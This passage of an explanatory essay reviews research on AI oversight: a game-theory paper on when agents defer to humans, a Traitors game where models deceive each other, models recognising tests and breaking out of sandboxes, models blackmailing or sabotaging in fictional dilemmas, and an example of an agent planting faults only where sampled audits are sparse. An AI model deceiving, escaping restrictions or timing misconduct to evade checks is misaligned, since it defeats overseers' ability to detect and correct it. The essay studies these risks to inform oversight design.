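Xu and colleagues conclude that whether strategic deception persists depends on the beliefs an agent can form, not on the real size of the penalties. They report that experiments with models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3-235B, fit the theory. They propose shaping what an AI can believe about its situation, which is work for a developer. A company that only uses the AI could at most test whether telling the AI about the checks changes its behaviour.

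### An agent that might cooperate

*The Oversight Game* sets out conditions under which an agent defers because deferring serves its own interests, which is the opposite extreme from a hostile opponent. The paper is mainly about people losing control of AI by accident, because they trust it too much or cannot keep up with the number of decisions it makes.

A trained agent proposes an action at each step. A control layer then chooses to "play", which means acting without permission, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

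| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | the proposed action goes ahead | the proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | the proposed action goes ahead | the human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

By the main theorem, which requires two conditions, if the agent benefits from playing instead of asking at some point, the human cannot be worse off as a result.

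The first condition is that the game has a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Each player's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. The second condition, which the paper calls the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking.

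Suppose the agent gains 3 by playing instead of asking. The potential must have risen by 3, and the human's remainder has not fallen, so the human also gains at least 3. The condition that her remainder does not fall would fail if she benefited from the questions themselves. If each question taught her something worth 5, her remainder would fall by 5 when the agent stopped asking, and she would lose 2 while the agent gained 3.

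A hostile agent never satisfies both conditions when it has something to gain. If its payoff is the exact opposite of the human's, she loses 3 whenever the agent gains 3. The potential also rises by 3, so her remainder must fall by 6 to leave her with a loss of 3, and that drop violates the ask-burden assumption.

The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem true by definition. A developer can choose the reward used in training but can't be sure that the trained agent's goals match it.

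The paper also gives a bound for interests that match only roughly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, an agent that benefits from switching to playing can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for one unsafe action in the paper's first experiment. Small differences in interests can therefore remove most of the protection in a long interaction.

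In that experiment, a simulated agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training with a shared reward, the agent no longer entered the lava. The agent asked for oversight and the human oversaw on about 28% of steps.

The second experiment used 144 office-style tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the roles of agent and human. On test tasks, the agent asked the human player at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. Both players were language models with the same reward, so the result shows that two cooperative systems can learn to divide the work. It is not evidence that an agent with different goals would defer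 to a human.

### How well do language models play?

Most of the evidence on competent planning comes from games in which researchers give a model an aim and test how well the model pursues it. In the Confidence Game experiment, the model nearly always chose the report that was best by its own estimates, but it misjudged how the user would react. It planned well from partly false beliefs, so it was closer to the agent Xu and colleagues describe than to a perfect strategist.

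*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) had ten copies of one language model play a party game. The three traitors were told who the other traitors were, while the seven faithful players were told only how many there were. Each round, the traitors removed one faithful player, and then everyone talked and voted somebody out. The traitors won if they became at least half of the group.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
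|---|---|---|---|
| Traitors who survived to the end | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| Faithful players' votes that went to a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |

Curvo concludes that the most advanced of the three models was better at deceiving but also easier to deceive, so skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detecting it. In the first vote, a faithful player who chose at random would have picked a traitor three times in eight. GPT-4o's faithful players did so only 10% of the time, so the discussion seems to have misled them. But every game pitted a model against copies of itself, so the traitors' success may be due as much to gullible opponents as to skilful lying. Curvo ran only ten games per model, and all three models are now several generations old.

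The result should still concern a company that uses one copy of a model to review another's work. However, neither experiment is evidence that models are hostile, because the instructions gave the models their motive. The experiments also did not test the ability that matters most in the theory of trust, which is to wait through months of honest work for one valuable opportunity.

### Do models know when they are being tested?

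The testing models depend on whether the agent can tell tests from real tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

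Anthropic also checks whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. An AI investigator examines signals inside the model during an automated audit, and a judge scores how clearly those signals link a belief that the situation is a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post, reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored high for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

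The 43% figure can't be used as the recognition rate in the coding-assistant model. It leaves out cases in which the model noticed a test and acted no differently, and it doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test during real work. A model that was equally suspicious of tests and real tasks could not tell them apart. If the agent did recognise 43% of 1,000 tests and never mistook a real task for a test, only 570 tests could catch it. An agent that passed would then commit about 18 violations in 10,000 real tasks instead of 10.

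As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. One comparison suggests that recognizing a test doesn't fully explain how a model behaves. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of a restricted environment. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.1 used something outside the environment in 21% of them and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. The two models had almost the same score for test awareness in the audits, so that kind of awareness can't easily account for the difference.

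A strategic agent would behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite for models that often reason about how they are being graded, which respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because of how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that treats an obstacle as part of a puzzle might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

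This counts against the view that today's models generally hide bad behaviour from testers. It is weaker evidence about any particular agent, because a few patient, misaligned models would hardly change the average. It also shows that recognising a test can make an AI look worse than it is, which none of the models of testing above allow for.

### Conduct that changes with the context

The assumption that an AI has stable aims is the weakest. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

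| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

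The advice resembled the test much less than the other material did, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas lowered misconduct in the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this is risky, because the developer loses a way to detect misalignment while most of it remains. After such training, a good result on the test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so by Bayes' rule it is little evidence that the model is aligned.

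Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training at the time, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, had not taught the model how to act when using tools on its own. In their view, it therefore treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do.

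Developers have since broadened their training, but the problem remains. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on good examples alone also doesn't fully determine a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both identical alignment training. The two models could end up with different values.

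An agent with one hidden aim and a plan to pursue it would have no reason to behave differently under another name. These results are therefore evidence that the models tested are not stable, calculating opponents, but they give no reason to trust those models.

### What a fixed type can mean

If an agent's behaviour depends on context, the overseer can still define the agent's type as how it would behave in every situation it might meet. That type stays fixed until the developer retrains the agent. But good behaviour in one situation may reveal little about how the agent will behave in the next.

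Suppose the software company gives its agent 20 kinds of task and thinks there is a 2% chance of misconduct in each. If the agent is misaligned either everywhere or nowhere, and a misaligned agent shows itself quickly, a clean record on 19 kinds means the twentieth is almost certainly safe. If each kind has an independent 2% chance of misconduct, the same record leaves the risk on the twentieth at 2%, and the chance of misconduct in at least one of the 20 kinds, before there is any record, is 33%.

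A patient strategist waiting for the twentieth kind of task would also leave the risk there at 2%, so the company should be equally slow to extend its trust in both cases. Realistic tests on that kind of task, however, would expose an agent whose behaviour depends on context but not a strategist that recognises the tests.

Dodge's plan copes with both, because Lieberman's limit assumes nothing about why faults occur or whether they follow a pattern. However, the limit applies only to the stream of changes that the company counts together. Suppose one change in 20 affects payments, and the agent plants faults only in those changes and only while the company is checking a tenth of changes. If the company requires a clean run of 90 changes, about 3% of all changes get through with a fault, which is well below the 9% limit but amounts to about 62% of the changes to payments.

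If the company keeps a separate record for each kind of task, the 9% limit also holds for payments. The start then takes longer, because the company must fully check at least 90 changes of each kind, or 1,800 in all, before it can use the useful mode everywhere. It would have to decide whether to repeat these checks after every retraining, and perhaps after a change to the agent's instructions or even its name.
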